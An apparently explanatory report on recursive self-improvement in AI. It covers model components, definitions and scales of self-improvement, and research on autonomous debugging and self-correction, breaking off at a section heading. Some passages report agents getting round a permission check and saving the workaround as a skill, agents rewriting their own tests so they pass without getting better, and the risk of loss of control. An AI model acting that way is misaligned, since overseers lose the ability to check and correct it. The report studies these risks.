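# Recursive self-improvement in AI systems: what debugging, tool use and strategy synthesis show

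## What an AI system consists of and which parts can be changed

Writing on recursive self-improvement, broadly the prospect of AI that helps build better AI, covers very different things. AI systems now correct their own answers, repair software, keep notes from one job to the next, rewrite parts of the code they run on and do some of the research at the companies that make them. What may improve ranges from one line in somebody's program to the method a company uses to train its next model. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the parts of an AI system.

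### The model and its weights

The central component is a language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. The model is a network in which layers of simple processing units pass signals forward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a weight as the strength of the connection between two units.

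Training software, rather than engineers, sets the weights through a very long series of small corrections. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At the start of training, a model fills the gap more or less at random. The software adjusts the weights slightly to make plausible words more likely, then repeats the process sentence by sentence over an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language.

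Most companies keep the details private, but *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) provides the data, code and intermediate versions for six models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight. (Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, is much larger, with 2.8 trillion weights, according to *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).) The K2 Team pretrained its model on 15.1 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The text came from the web, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and a large part of it was synthetic, meaning generated by software. A shorter stage then used 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, including long documents and records of agents at work.

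The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks instead of imitating text. The K2 Team had its model work in a sandbox (a sealed-off computer), with a search engine or with a simulated user. A verifier scored the outcome of each attempt, and the training software adjusted the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. The team trained a separate model this way for each of five kinds of task, merged the five, and trained the merged model on worked demonstrations to close the remaining gaps. All this later training took 13.3 days. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

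The training process produces the weights. It includes the data, the objectives, the algorithms and code, the hardware, and many human decisions. The K2 Team, for instance, chose its mixture of training data in advance by using small experiments to predict how a full-sized model would score on benchmarks. A different mixture would have produced different weights. Once training ends, the computer reads the weights to answer questions, but ordinary use does not change them, no matter how many questions it answers.

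### The harness

A model on its own takes in text and puts out text, but it cannot open a file or run a program. For that it needs a harness (sometimes called scaffolding), the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools, keeps track of what has happened and determines when to stop. An agent is a model that runs in a harness, repeatedly acting and observing the result. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) compares the model to a draft horse, which has the power, and the harness to the tack that connects the horse to the cart and steers it.

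*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message.

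The model retains nothing between these calls, so Codex sends the entire history again each time. When the history grows too long for the model's context window (the most text it can handle at once), the harness replaces it with a condensed version. An agent that appears to remember what it did ten minutes ago is therefore using text that the harness included in the current call.

de Macedo gives four conditions for a harness: a loop, tools, some management of what enters the context window, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. Take away the loop and the system answers once and stops. Without the control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported doing. Learning is absent from the list. A harness works around the model and need not modify it at all.

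Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, put the same anatomy into a formula. At version *k* an agent is

A⁽ᵏ⁾ = (M⁽ᵏ⁾, H⁽ᵏ⁾; E⁽ᵏ⁾)

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment in which the agent works. The semicolon sets the environment apart, because it lies outside the agent. The notation makes one thing easy to see: version *k* + 1 can outperform version *k* although M is identical in both. The software around a model can also restrict it. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with the same weights. Fable 5, the version for general use, has additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

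### The evaluator

Whether a change is an improvement depends on the test used to judge it. If an agent rewrites a program so that it runs twice as fast but uses three times the memory, the new version is better on a test of speed and worse on a test of memory use. Whatever decides that one version is better than another is an evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement in terms of an evaluator, without which "better" has no meaning.

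Evaluators vary considerably in reliability. A formal proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. A test suite checks only the cases its author thought of. A second model acting as judge can grade almost anything, including essays, but its grades may be wrong, and human raters also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues rank a model's unaided assessment of its own work as the weakest evaluator. They find that demonstrated self-improvement tends to be strongest where the evaluator is strongest, which is one reason so much of the evidence comes from code and mathematics.

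Evaluators are also used during training. For the K2 model, they included the verifiers that scored its attempts and the benchmarks used to choose its data mixture. An error in either would have affected the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, for example, strengthens whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

### One repaired program

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software includes an example of how the parts work together. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file named auth.ts. The model requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests and reads two files, the program and its tests. Next it requests an edit to auth.ts and a second test run, and all three tests pass. The loop ends when the model sends a message without a tool request. The task takes four turns; with a limit of two, the harness would have stopped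 the agent before the edit. The sample output for a similar job shows a cost of about three cents.

The session changes auth.ts and leaves a transcript on the user's disk. It doesn't change the weights, the harness or the process that trained the model. The tests are also unchanged, so passing them is some evidence that the fix works. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, each new session starts without the earlier conversation, so if the same kind of bug appears tomorrow in another project, the agent will approach it just as it did this one. A correction like this, which leaves the system unchanged, is task-local.

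The company might later collect transcripts as training data (OpenAI lists information from users among its sources), but then a training run would change the weights, and the repair would only have supplied material for it. Those four turns would take the same skill whatever auth.ts was for, but the consequences could be very different. If the file had been part of the harness, the same steps would have changed the agent, and if it had been part of a company's training code, they might have changed the next model.

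### Where a change can land

An AI system can be changed in six places. In five of them, a change can be persistent, meaning it stays in the system and affects later tasks.

| Where the change lands | Example | How long it lasts | Who normally makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer or piece of work | A corrected line in auth.ts | As long as the owner keeps the work; the agent carries nothing forward | The agent, at a user's request |
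| Memory or tools | A note on how to run a project's tests; a script saved for reuse | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Users and the agent itself |
| Harness code | A new rule for when to stop or what to condense | Until the next version of the software | Engineers; in some experiments, the agent |
| Weights | A further round of reinforcement learning | As long as anyone runs that model, in every copy | The developer's staff, with training software |
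| Training process | A new data mixture or algorithm | From one model to the next, until the developer revises it | The developer's researchers, increasingly with AI assistance |
| Evaluator | A stricter test suite; a new scoring model | As long as people rely on it, and longer in whatever it has selected | Whoever sets the goal: users, benchmark designers, developers |

Memory is the easiest place to make a lasting change, and it is already in everyday use. At the start of a session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads a file of instructions that the user writes and a file of notes that the model writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences. The model loses what it recorded in its notes if that file is deleted. Both files enter the prompt as context, and Anthropic warns that nothing forces the model to follow them. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the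 model's own notes load automatically, whichever limit comes first.

How much such notes help depends on the model's weights. When Anthropic gave its models a persistent set of files while they played the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Crediting such a gain to "the AI" leaves unclear which part of the system produced it. An ability can also move from the harness into the model, making earlier work on the harness unnecessary. Earlier Claude models needed an elaborate harness to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished the game using only screenshots.

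The table simplifies in places. Test-time training updates a model's weights while it is in use, and the updates typically last only for the session. Chen and colleagues place it between revised outputs, which are lost when the episode ends, and harness changes, which can accumulate indefinitely. Keeping a piece of work also does not move it to another row. However long a repaired program runs, Liu and colleagues count the repair as a lasting improvement of the agent only if it also changes something the agent reuses.

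An agent may write new harness code while an engineer decides whether to install it. Nearly all the work that Chen and colleagues surveyed uses an automatic signal as a provisional measure of improvement and has a person audit the outcome. Systems that generate, check and apply their own changes without human review are rare, and Chen and colleagues consider those that revise their own evaluator the most consequential. An agent that can rewrite its own tests can pass them without getting better at the task.

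Which part of an AI system is changed matters for catastrophic risk because it determines how far a mistake can spread and whether anyone can still reverse it. A bad edit to auth.ts harms one program, and the user can undo it from the snapshot that Claude Code takes before each edit. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy of the model, including those a company uses for its own research. If those copies help write the training code for a successor, or the tests it must pass, the successor may inherit the flaw while the check that should have caught it gets weaker. The worst outcome is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Anthropic tracks two dangers of this general kind: misaligned systems with deep access to sensitive assets, and AI that dramatically accelerates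 research in fields that include AI itself. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the first already applied to that model, though with very low risk, and that the second did not yet apply.

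## What counts as recursive self-improvement

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is older than any system that could attempt it. Early writers were describing imaginary machines, so they could define the idea by its end point. Researchers now apply the phrase to real cases, from agents that edit their own instructions to companies that write most of their code with AI. The disagreement over whether recursive self-improvement has begun is therefore partly about what the phrase means.

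### From Good to the Gödel machine

In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the argument in full. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", a line repeated in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

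Good's argument starts from a machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual activity, so it does not cover a system that writes code faster than any engineer but chooses its projects badly. It also leaves open how large each improvement is, since a machine might design a better one and the next step might still be ten times as hard. Good's machine designs other machines, so it does not have to rewrite itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, read Good as describing a feedback process, which can run through several agents, people and machines.

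In the late 1940s, John von Neumann considered whether a machine could build anything better than itself. Factory machines make things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that von Neumann proposed a critical size for automata. Below that size, an automaton builds something less complex than itself, and above it, an automaton can build something equally or more complex. He never found a precise definition of this complexity.

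Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in work on what he called seed AI, a first system that people build and that then takes over its own development. According to Zhang and colleagues, Yudkowsky counted self-improvement as recursive when it expands a system's capacity to improve, and excluded changes that only raise its performance at tasks. A chess program that learns to play better chess would not qualify unless it also got better at making chess programs.

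Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, described in a 2007 paper, is the strictest version of the idea. It is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, provided it first proves that the rewrite will help. One part of the program works at a task and collects reward. Another part, running alongside, searches for proofs. It begins with axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the goal and the program's own code, and it derives theorems from them until it reaches one of this form:

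u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

Here u is the machine's expected total future reward. Once the machine has such a proof, it installs the new code, which may include a new proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality matters most because it represents the value of continuing to search, which includes the option of adopting any better rewrite the search might later find. Proving that switching is better than waiting therefore requires accounting for those rewrites. A change that helped now but blocked a larger gain later would not pass. The machine also needs no separate procedure for improving the way it improves itself, because the same theorem covers changes to the task-solving code and to the proof searcher.

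This guarantee depends on the axioms, and nobody has axioms from which to prove how an edit to a language model will affect its performance in the real world. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also implies that some helpful rewrites can't be proved helpful, so the machine can't make them. Zhang and colleagues find that working systems, including several with "Gödel" in their names, have replaced proof with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

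### Three current senses

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement is any contribution by AI to the making of AI. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report: AI speeds up AI research, the research produces faster and more capable AI, and that AI speeds up research again. They say the loop can take many forms, such as a model curating or creating training data for the next generation, which they think is plausibly happening already. Recursive self-improvement has begun by this standard, but the standard is so easy to meet that we learn little from this about where the process is going.

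Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". Anthropic thinks the main thing its models lack is research judgement, the ability to choose which problems matter and which results to trust. Yang, a researcher interviewed by Der Spiegel (2026), applies a similar standard. Yang says a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself, whereas people still decide which part of the code today's AI should improve and still have to check the result. This definition is the most directly relevant to loss of control, because Anthropic worries that the rare misbehaviour of present models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their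 successors.

A third sense concerns the resources needed for the next improvement, regardless of autonomy. The improver is the part of a system, or the whole system, that proposes and makes the changes. An improver gain occurs when a later improver gets better results than an earlier one from the same starting system with the same budget. These gains compound when they continue from one system to the next, with each system helping to produce the following one.

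Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes this precise. Let r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on be a sequence of systems, and let w(r, q) be the least work that system r needs to make an improvement of size q. A step in the sequence shows "recursive gain" if system rₜ helped to produce rₜ₊₁ and

w(rₜ₊₁, q) < w(rₜ, q)

or if the successor can make a larger improvement with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains along the whole sequence, with one evaluator and one way of counting work throughout. Sunehag measures each improvement against the system that produced it, because a fixed target would mislead. A system that starts closer to the target reaches it with less effort even if it is no better at improving things.

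Under this definition, if work comes in whole steps and the first improvement took 100 of them, the number of steps needed for an equal improvement can fall at most 99 times. A longer sequence has to deliver bigger improvements or draw on more information. The definition also admits very simple systems. In one of Sunehag's examples, a procedure searches an unordered catalogue and keeps the entries it has sorted along the way, so each later search takes fewer steps. This meets the criterion for a limited number of rounds, but nobody would expect it to lead to an intelligence explosion. Meeting the criterion on a task like this is therefore much less alarming than meeting it on the task of building AI over many generations.

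*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) uses "compounding" more strictly, to mean improver gains that grow over time. A sequence of constant gains would meet Sunehag's standard but not this one.

### Autonomy and compounding come apart

In one of the futures Anthropic describes, AI does most of the work of AI development while people still set research directions and judge results. Efficiency gains still compound, until a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic thinks its evidence points towards this future, and expects the speed-up to continue even if its models never acquire good research judgement. No system in this scenario builds its successor alone, but staff and models together could keep getting better at producing the next model. Sunehag's definition allows for this because people can count as part of the system.

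A system can also be fully autonomous without its progress accelerating. For example, an automated laboratory might train each new model without human help, with each model slightly better than the last but taking twice as much computation to produce. Its progress would slow down unless someone kept adding chips. A system that runs the same fixed training recipe forever would be another example.

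Faster progress does not by itself establish recursive self-improvement either. Sunehag points out that AI can advance faster even while each comparable improvement takes more work, as long as the work done per month grows faster still. That work is growing. GitHub, the main public store of software, reported 7.38 billion code changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Suppose one model took 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million hours of chip time, and an equally large step to its successor took 200 hours of researchers' time and five million hours of chip time. If researchers were the scarce resource, the successor would arrive sooner. Whether it took less work depends on which hours one counts, and Sunehag recommends counting the two separately.

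The two properties also carry different risks. Autonomy removes the people who might notice that a successor has inherited a fault, and compounding leaves less time to respond to the fault.

### Four kinds of change

The three senses leave open which part of the system has to change. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies, 90 of which describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and distinguished four kinds of change. A robot learning to grasp objects, an example adapted from *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026), can illustrate all four.

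- The robot feels a cup slipping and tightens its grip. This is a task-local correction, and the next attempt starts from the old behaviour.
- It updates its grasping policy from a record of failed attempts. This is a persistent change.
- It detects that its records contain too few slips, changes how it gathers practice data and uses the new procedure in later training. This is a change to the improver.
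- It revises the test of a successful grasp. This is a change to the evaluator.

A persistent change can already be dangerous. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses the workaround once and doesn't save it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and applies it in later jobs. A model trained on records of those jobs may learn the same workaround.

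Whether a persistent change is also a change to the improver depends on how the system uses the altered part. A robot may use a model of its surroundings to plan a movement or to generate practice material for training. Han and colleagues count the first use as part of the robot's ability to act and the second as part of its ability to learn, even if the model's parameters are the same. A system allowed to edit its improver may make it worse, and the only way to find out is to compare the original and edited versions from equal starting points.

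Changes to the evaluator differ from other changes because they alter what "better" means. In their survey of the field, Chen and colleagues use this as the main distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed external evaluator and tends to settle as the system approaches the best score it can reach. Open-ended self-improvement changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external reference, so nothing guarantees that it settles or that later versions are better by the standards of the people who started it. Nearly all the surveyed papers study the bounded kind.

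The distinction is less clear than the two definitions suggest. An agent may rewrite the code it uses to improve itself but still have to pass a test suite it cannot change. Similarly, a Gödel machine may rewrite everything, including its goal, but it must first prove that each rewrite is better by its current goal. For safety, how changes are evaluated seems to merit more attention than how much code a system may edit, because a protected evaluator gives people a way to detect that something has gone wrong.

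### Scales of self-improvement

Several researchers sort systems into levels of recursive self-improvement rather than asking only whether they qualify. The best known recent proposal is "The Last AI Built by Humans", a September 2026 roadmap by 35 Chinese researchers, described in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Zhang and colleagues sort current systems using an older three-level scale, which Roman Yampolskiy published in 2015. Han and colleagues offer a scale for robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers another.

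| Scale | What it ranks | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 1 to 3 | What the change achieves | Code that alters itself without getting better, as some computer viruses do | The system improves its ability to improve |
| "The Last AI Built by Humans", 1 to 5 | How much of the process AI directs | AI carries out upgrades that people designed | AI redesigns the improvement process |
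| Han and colleagues, 0 to 3 | How much the evidence establishes | Adaptation that the next reset erases | A revised improver beats the old one under equal conditions |
| Zhou and colleagues, 0 to 5 | What a robot gains without human help | No lasting change, or changes that depend on people | Everything level 4 requires, plus recursive gain |

In the middle of the Chinese scale, the AI gradually takes over more decisions. At Level 2 it diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them, and at Levels 3 and 4 it also decides what to learn next and how to adapt once in use. The roadmap classifies 491 papers and puts 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. Zhang and colleagues place nearly all current systems at the middle of Yampolskiy's three levels and none convincingly at the top.

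The two findings are compatible, even though both top levels concern the process of improvement. A paper reaches Level 5 of the roadmap if its AI is allowed to redesign that process, while Yampolskiy's top level also requires the redesign to work. Han and colleagues put these requirements at separate levels, with level 2 requiring an inherited revision of the improver and level 3 requiring proof that the revision helps. They record human involvement separately, so a heavily supervised system could reach the top level. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, give no credit for changes that depend on people stepping in or labelling data during improvement.

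A high level also doesn't reliably indicate danger. The Rundown AI notes that at Level 5 of the Chinese scale, people may still set the objectives, protect the tests and veto releases. A Level 5 system with those controls might be safer than a Level 2 system that nobody monitors.

### Four hard cases

A compiler translates a program from the language programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can compile itself. Suppose they add an optimisation that makes compiled programs run twice as fast. The old compiler translates the new source code into a compiler that produces fast programs but is itself slow. This compiler then translates the same source code again and produces a compiler that is fast too. A third pass yields exactly the same program as the second, so the process stops. Self-application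 has given one gain, but the programmers designed the optimisation, and the compiler cannot make a further improvement on its own. If the programmers count as part of the system, there is a small improver gain, because they spend less time waiting for the next version to compile.

A program that learns chess by self-play comes closer to recursive self-improvement. After each round of games, training software adjusts the program's weights to favour the moves that won, and the stronger version becomes the opponent in the next round. Chen and colleagues class self-play as a form of training in which the model generates its own tasks or opponents. No person needs to supply games, so in a narrow sense each version produces its successor unaided. However, people wrote the learning algorithm, and it stays the same throughout. The rules of chess determine who won, which makes this a pure case of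 bounded improvement. Although the process is highly autonomous, its gains compound little. Better opponents may make some early rounds more productive, but the gains per game shrink as play approaches the best that the network can manage.

Engineers have long designed chips with software that runs on earlier chips. This feedback loop runs through people, programs and factories, and no chip designed its own successor. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the loop has multiplied computation per dollar by about 1.5 each year for six decades. It is harder to tell whether the loop compounds, because steady growth may depend on rising research effort. Sunehag cites economic research that found research effort rising and research productivity falling across a range of industries and products. If chips fit that pattern, each advance took more research than the one before, and the industry kept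 its pace by increasing its effort. AI now contributes to the loop directly. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that searches for better algorithms, has improved circuits in production chips, which is enough to count as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense.

The last case is a company whose staff use its own model to build the next one. At Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026. This is clearly recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but not in the autonomous-successor sense, because people choose the goals and decide which results to trust. Whether the improvements compound is still an open question. Each new model would have to make the next improvement easier, and AI could write a high share of the code even while improvements get harder.

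### The dispute over "self"

In three of these cases it is hard to say what the "self" is, which Salvaggio raises as an objection to the whole idea. An improvement loop needs an automated signal to replace human judgement on a particular task, and a model cannot at present generate equally good signals for every layer of its own architecture. A swarm of agents does not help much, because they all share the same training and need variety from elsewhere. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where repetition turns sound into noise. If the useful signals, data and corrections come from outside, then the term "self-improvement" credits the model with work that people and other machines did.

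Even when AI does all the work, the improved system may not be the same agent as the one that built it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with goals of their own. The improved system is then a separate agent, and the AI that made it faces the same control problem that people face with AI. On this view, an AI trying to preserve its goals might have reason to hesitate before building a stronger one.

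Genewein and colleagues reply that "self" refers only to the structure of a process whose products feed back into it, and does not imply a single machine that keeps its identity from one version to the next. Biologists similarly call a population self-sustaining even though no individual animal sustains itself forever. This reading does not undermine Good's argument, which requires only machines that design machines.

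The reply answers the complaint about identity but leaves open where the process begins and ends. A boundary around the model alone excludes most of what makes the next model better, while one around the whole economy makes every advance in AI count as self-improvement. Sunehag requires an author to fix the boundary before comparing two systems and to count all the work inside it, including that of outside contributors whose code or expertise goes into training. This makes claims comparable, but it doesn't establish which boundary should matter to a regulator. For a regulator concerned about speed, the relevant system is the company with its staff, models and chips. The boundary should leave the people out if the concern is loss of control, because that depends on how much of the process would continue without their consent.

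## Autonomous debugging

Debugging, or finding and removing faults in a program, is the most ordinary behaviour that people cite as early evidence of recursive self-improvement. The agent that repaired auth.ts used at least part of the skill it would need to repair its own harness or the code that trains its successor.

### The debugging loop

An agent writes a program, runs it and reads the error message or the failed test. It then forms a hypothesis about the cause, edits the code and runs it again. The loop ends when the program passes its checks or the agent runs out of time or money.

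In an example from *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a model had to query a database for customers who had both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". Its first query looked for orders with either status, so it also returned customers with only one kind. The model described the query in plain language, compared the description with the question and changed "or" to "and". The new query returned an empty table, because a single order cannot have two statuses. On the third try, the model listed the customers with each status and kept those on both lists. Its first diagnosis was only partly right, and running the edited query exposed the mistake.

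Some failures give a model more information about their cause than others. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four chances to repair each program that failed its tests on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. The models fixed about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the error message points to the missing name. They fixed only about 45% of failures where the program ran normally but produced the wrong answer, because the message shows the symptom and the model has to work out the cause.

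### Outside feedback and self-review

A model can debug its code using failed tests, which give it information from outside itself. It can also reread its own answer and look for mistakes, with no test, tool or person to confirm that there are any. The two procedures look similar in a transcript, but experiments in 2023 found a large difference in how well they work.

Chen, Lin and colleagues proposed Self-Debug, a method in which a model writes a program, explains it line by line and then receives feedback from tests or its own judgement. The method requires no retraining, only a few worked examples in the prompt. The researchers allowed up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took no more than three. In one experiment, models translated 560 programs from C++ to Python, with ten tests for each. GPT-3.5 went from 89.1% correct to 92.7% when it received the test results, but did not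 improve without them.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) has a single model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, for up to four rounds. In one example, the draft program added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. In its criticism, the model gave the formula n(n + 1)/2, which produces the sum directly, and the revision used it. Across seven tasks, revised outputs scored about 20 percentage points higher on average than first drafts. Many of the largest gains came on tasks such as writing dialogue, where people or GPT-4 picked the version they preferred. School mathematics showed almost no gain, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain in mathematics rose to more than 5 points.

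Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell after the first review and again after the second. GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The models could not reliably judge their own answers, so they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

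Huang and colleagues also explained why some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction. Some stopped revision as soon as the model's answer matched the correct one, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Others started with a poor prompt. Self-Refine had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67% on a task that required writing a sentence containing a long list of given words. With a clearer initial instruction, a single attempt scored 81.8%, and adding self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

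| Task for GPT-4 | Feedback | First answer | After revision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating C++ to Python | Test results and the model's own explanation | 77.3% | 90.4% | Chen, Lin and colleagues |
| Translating C++ to Python | The model's own explanation and judgement | 77.3% | 78.0% | Chen, Lin and colleagues |
| School mathematics | The model's own criticism | 92.9% | 93.1% | Madaan and colleagues |
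| School mathematics | The model's own review, two rounds | 95.5% | 89.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| School mathematics | Correct answers, used to decide when to stop | 95.5% | 97.5% | Huang and colleagues |

These percentages describe models that are long outdated. The explanation still applies, because any model working at the edge of its ability will encounter answers it cannot judge. Chen and colleagues report in their survey of the field that papers on unaided self-correction have become rare and that almost every new system checks its work against something external, such as a program run or a retrieved document. They call this "a retreat from autonomy that improved reliability". Self-review still has some value for explicit, easily checked requirements such as a word limit.

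Researchers have also begun to train models directly to correct their own answers. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods from 2025, SCoRe and S²R. General progress in models may not be enough to improve this skill. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger models do. The errors that strong models still make are deeper and harder for them to fix.

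### Repairing compared with starting again

Even with good tests, a repair uses time and computation that could have gone into a fresh attempt. Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds 40% of the time. Two independent attempts both fail 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time. If the agent instead uses its second attempt to repair the first program, its chance of success is

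0.4 + 0.6r

where r is the share of failed programs that the repair fixes. This is greater than 0.64 only if r is greater than 0.4. One attempt plus one repair therefore wins only if the repair succeeds more often than a fresh attempt would.

The calculation assumes that the agent has a test that shows whether a program works. Without one, it would have to choose between its two programs at random, and its success rate would fall back to 40%. The calculation also assumes that a repair takes as much compute as a fresh attempt. If a repair took twice as much, an attempt plus a repair would use the same compute as three fresh attempts, which together succeed 78.4% of the time. The repair would then have to work 64% of the time to match them.

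Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which helps the case for repair. Suppose half the tasks have a 70% success rate and the other half 10%. The average is still 40%, but most failures come from the hard half. A second fresh attempt would solve only 25% of all the failed tasks, so a repair needs to solve more than 25% of them to do better.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with generating new ones on 300 programming problems. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and made one repair to each, its pass rate was 5% higher than with 20 new programs. When it wrote two programs and made ten repairs to each, its pass rate was 3% lower than with 22 new ones. A wider range of starting programs made it more likely that at least one was close to correct. The researchers assumed access to a full set of tests, which real software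 projects often lack.

"Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?" also found that GPT-4's ability to diagnose errors limited its ability to repair them. Sixteen programmers explained what was wrong with 40 incorrect programs GPT-4 had written. When GPT-4 used their explanations, 52.6% of its repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. The programmers also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

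Work in 2026 suggests that repair becomes more worthwhile as models improve. In Arimbur's experiments, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3 solved 93.3% of the HumanEval problems with repairs and 90.9% with five fresh attempts. Repair also used less than half as many tokens. The smaller, 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 solved more problems with fresh attempts (79.9%) than with repairs (76.8%). Repair's lead on the larger model is only four problems, and the fresh attempts were generated with more randomness, so feedback may not explain all of the difference.

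*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separates the effect of feedback from the benefit of trying again. After a failure, a model either started afresh or tried to repair its failed program, given either a bare notice that the program was wrong or the actual test output. Each model had up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion weights solved 74.9% of problems by starting afresh and 68.8% by repair, whether or not it saw the test output. Compared with no retries, repair would have appeared to gain 12.2 points.

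Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. Models that were shown their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh. At 7 billion weights, the difference in success was no longer statistically significant, apparently because a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point. Neither Verma nor Arimbur compared repair with fresh attempts in a leading model, and both used short, self-contained problems, whereas starting again in a large codebase can mean discarding hours of useful work.

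Developers also now train models to use feedback from running code. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) did this with reinforcement learning on competition programming problems. Earlier models had done worse on such problems when they revised their solutions repeatedly than when they sampled solutions independently. The new method cut the number of samples needed by a factor of about ten.

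*ExecCritic* (2026) describes a training scheme that guards against some obvious shortcuts. The model is given the result of one test, but not the test's code, and can revise its repair for up to five rounds before the full official test suite checks the final version. A repair that tampers with the tests receives no reward. Repairs that work the first time receive more than those that need revision, which encourages good first attempts.

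Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, trained an existing model on compiler errors and failed tests. On 26 tasks in C++, the model succeeded 45.2% of the time in the first round and 61.5% within two rounds, so it repaired about 30% of its failures. If all the tasks were equally hard, two fresh attempts would have reached 70%, so these figures do not show that repairing a failed attempt works better than starting again.

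This kind of training can improve an agent's later repairs, whereas the agent keeps nothing from an ordinary repair unless the harness saves a lesson. Researchers still choose the tasks and rewards and start the training run.

### What agents can repair now

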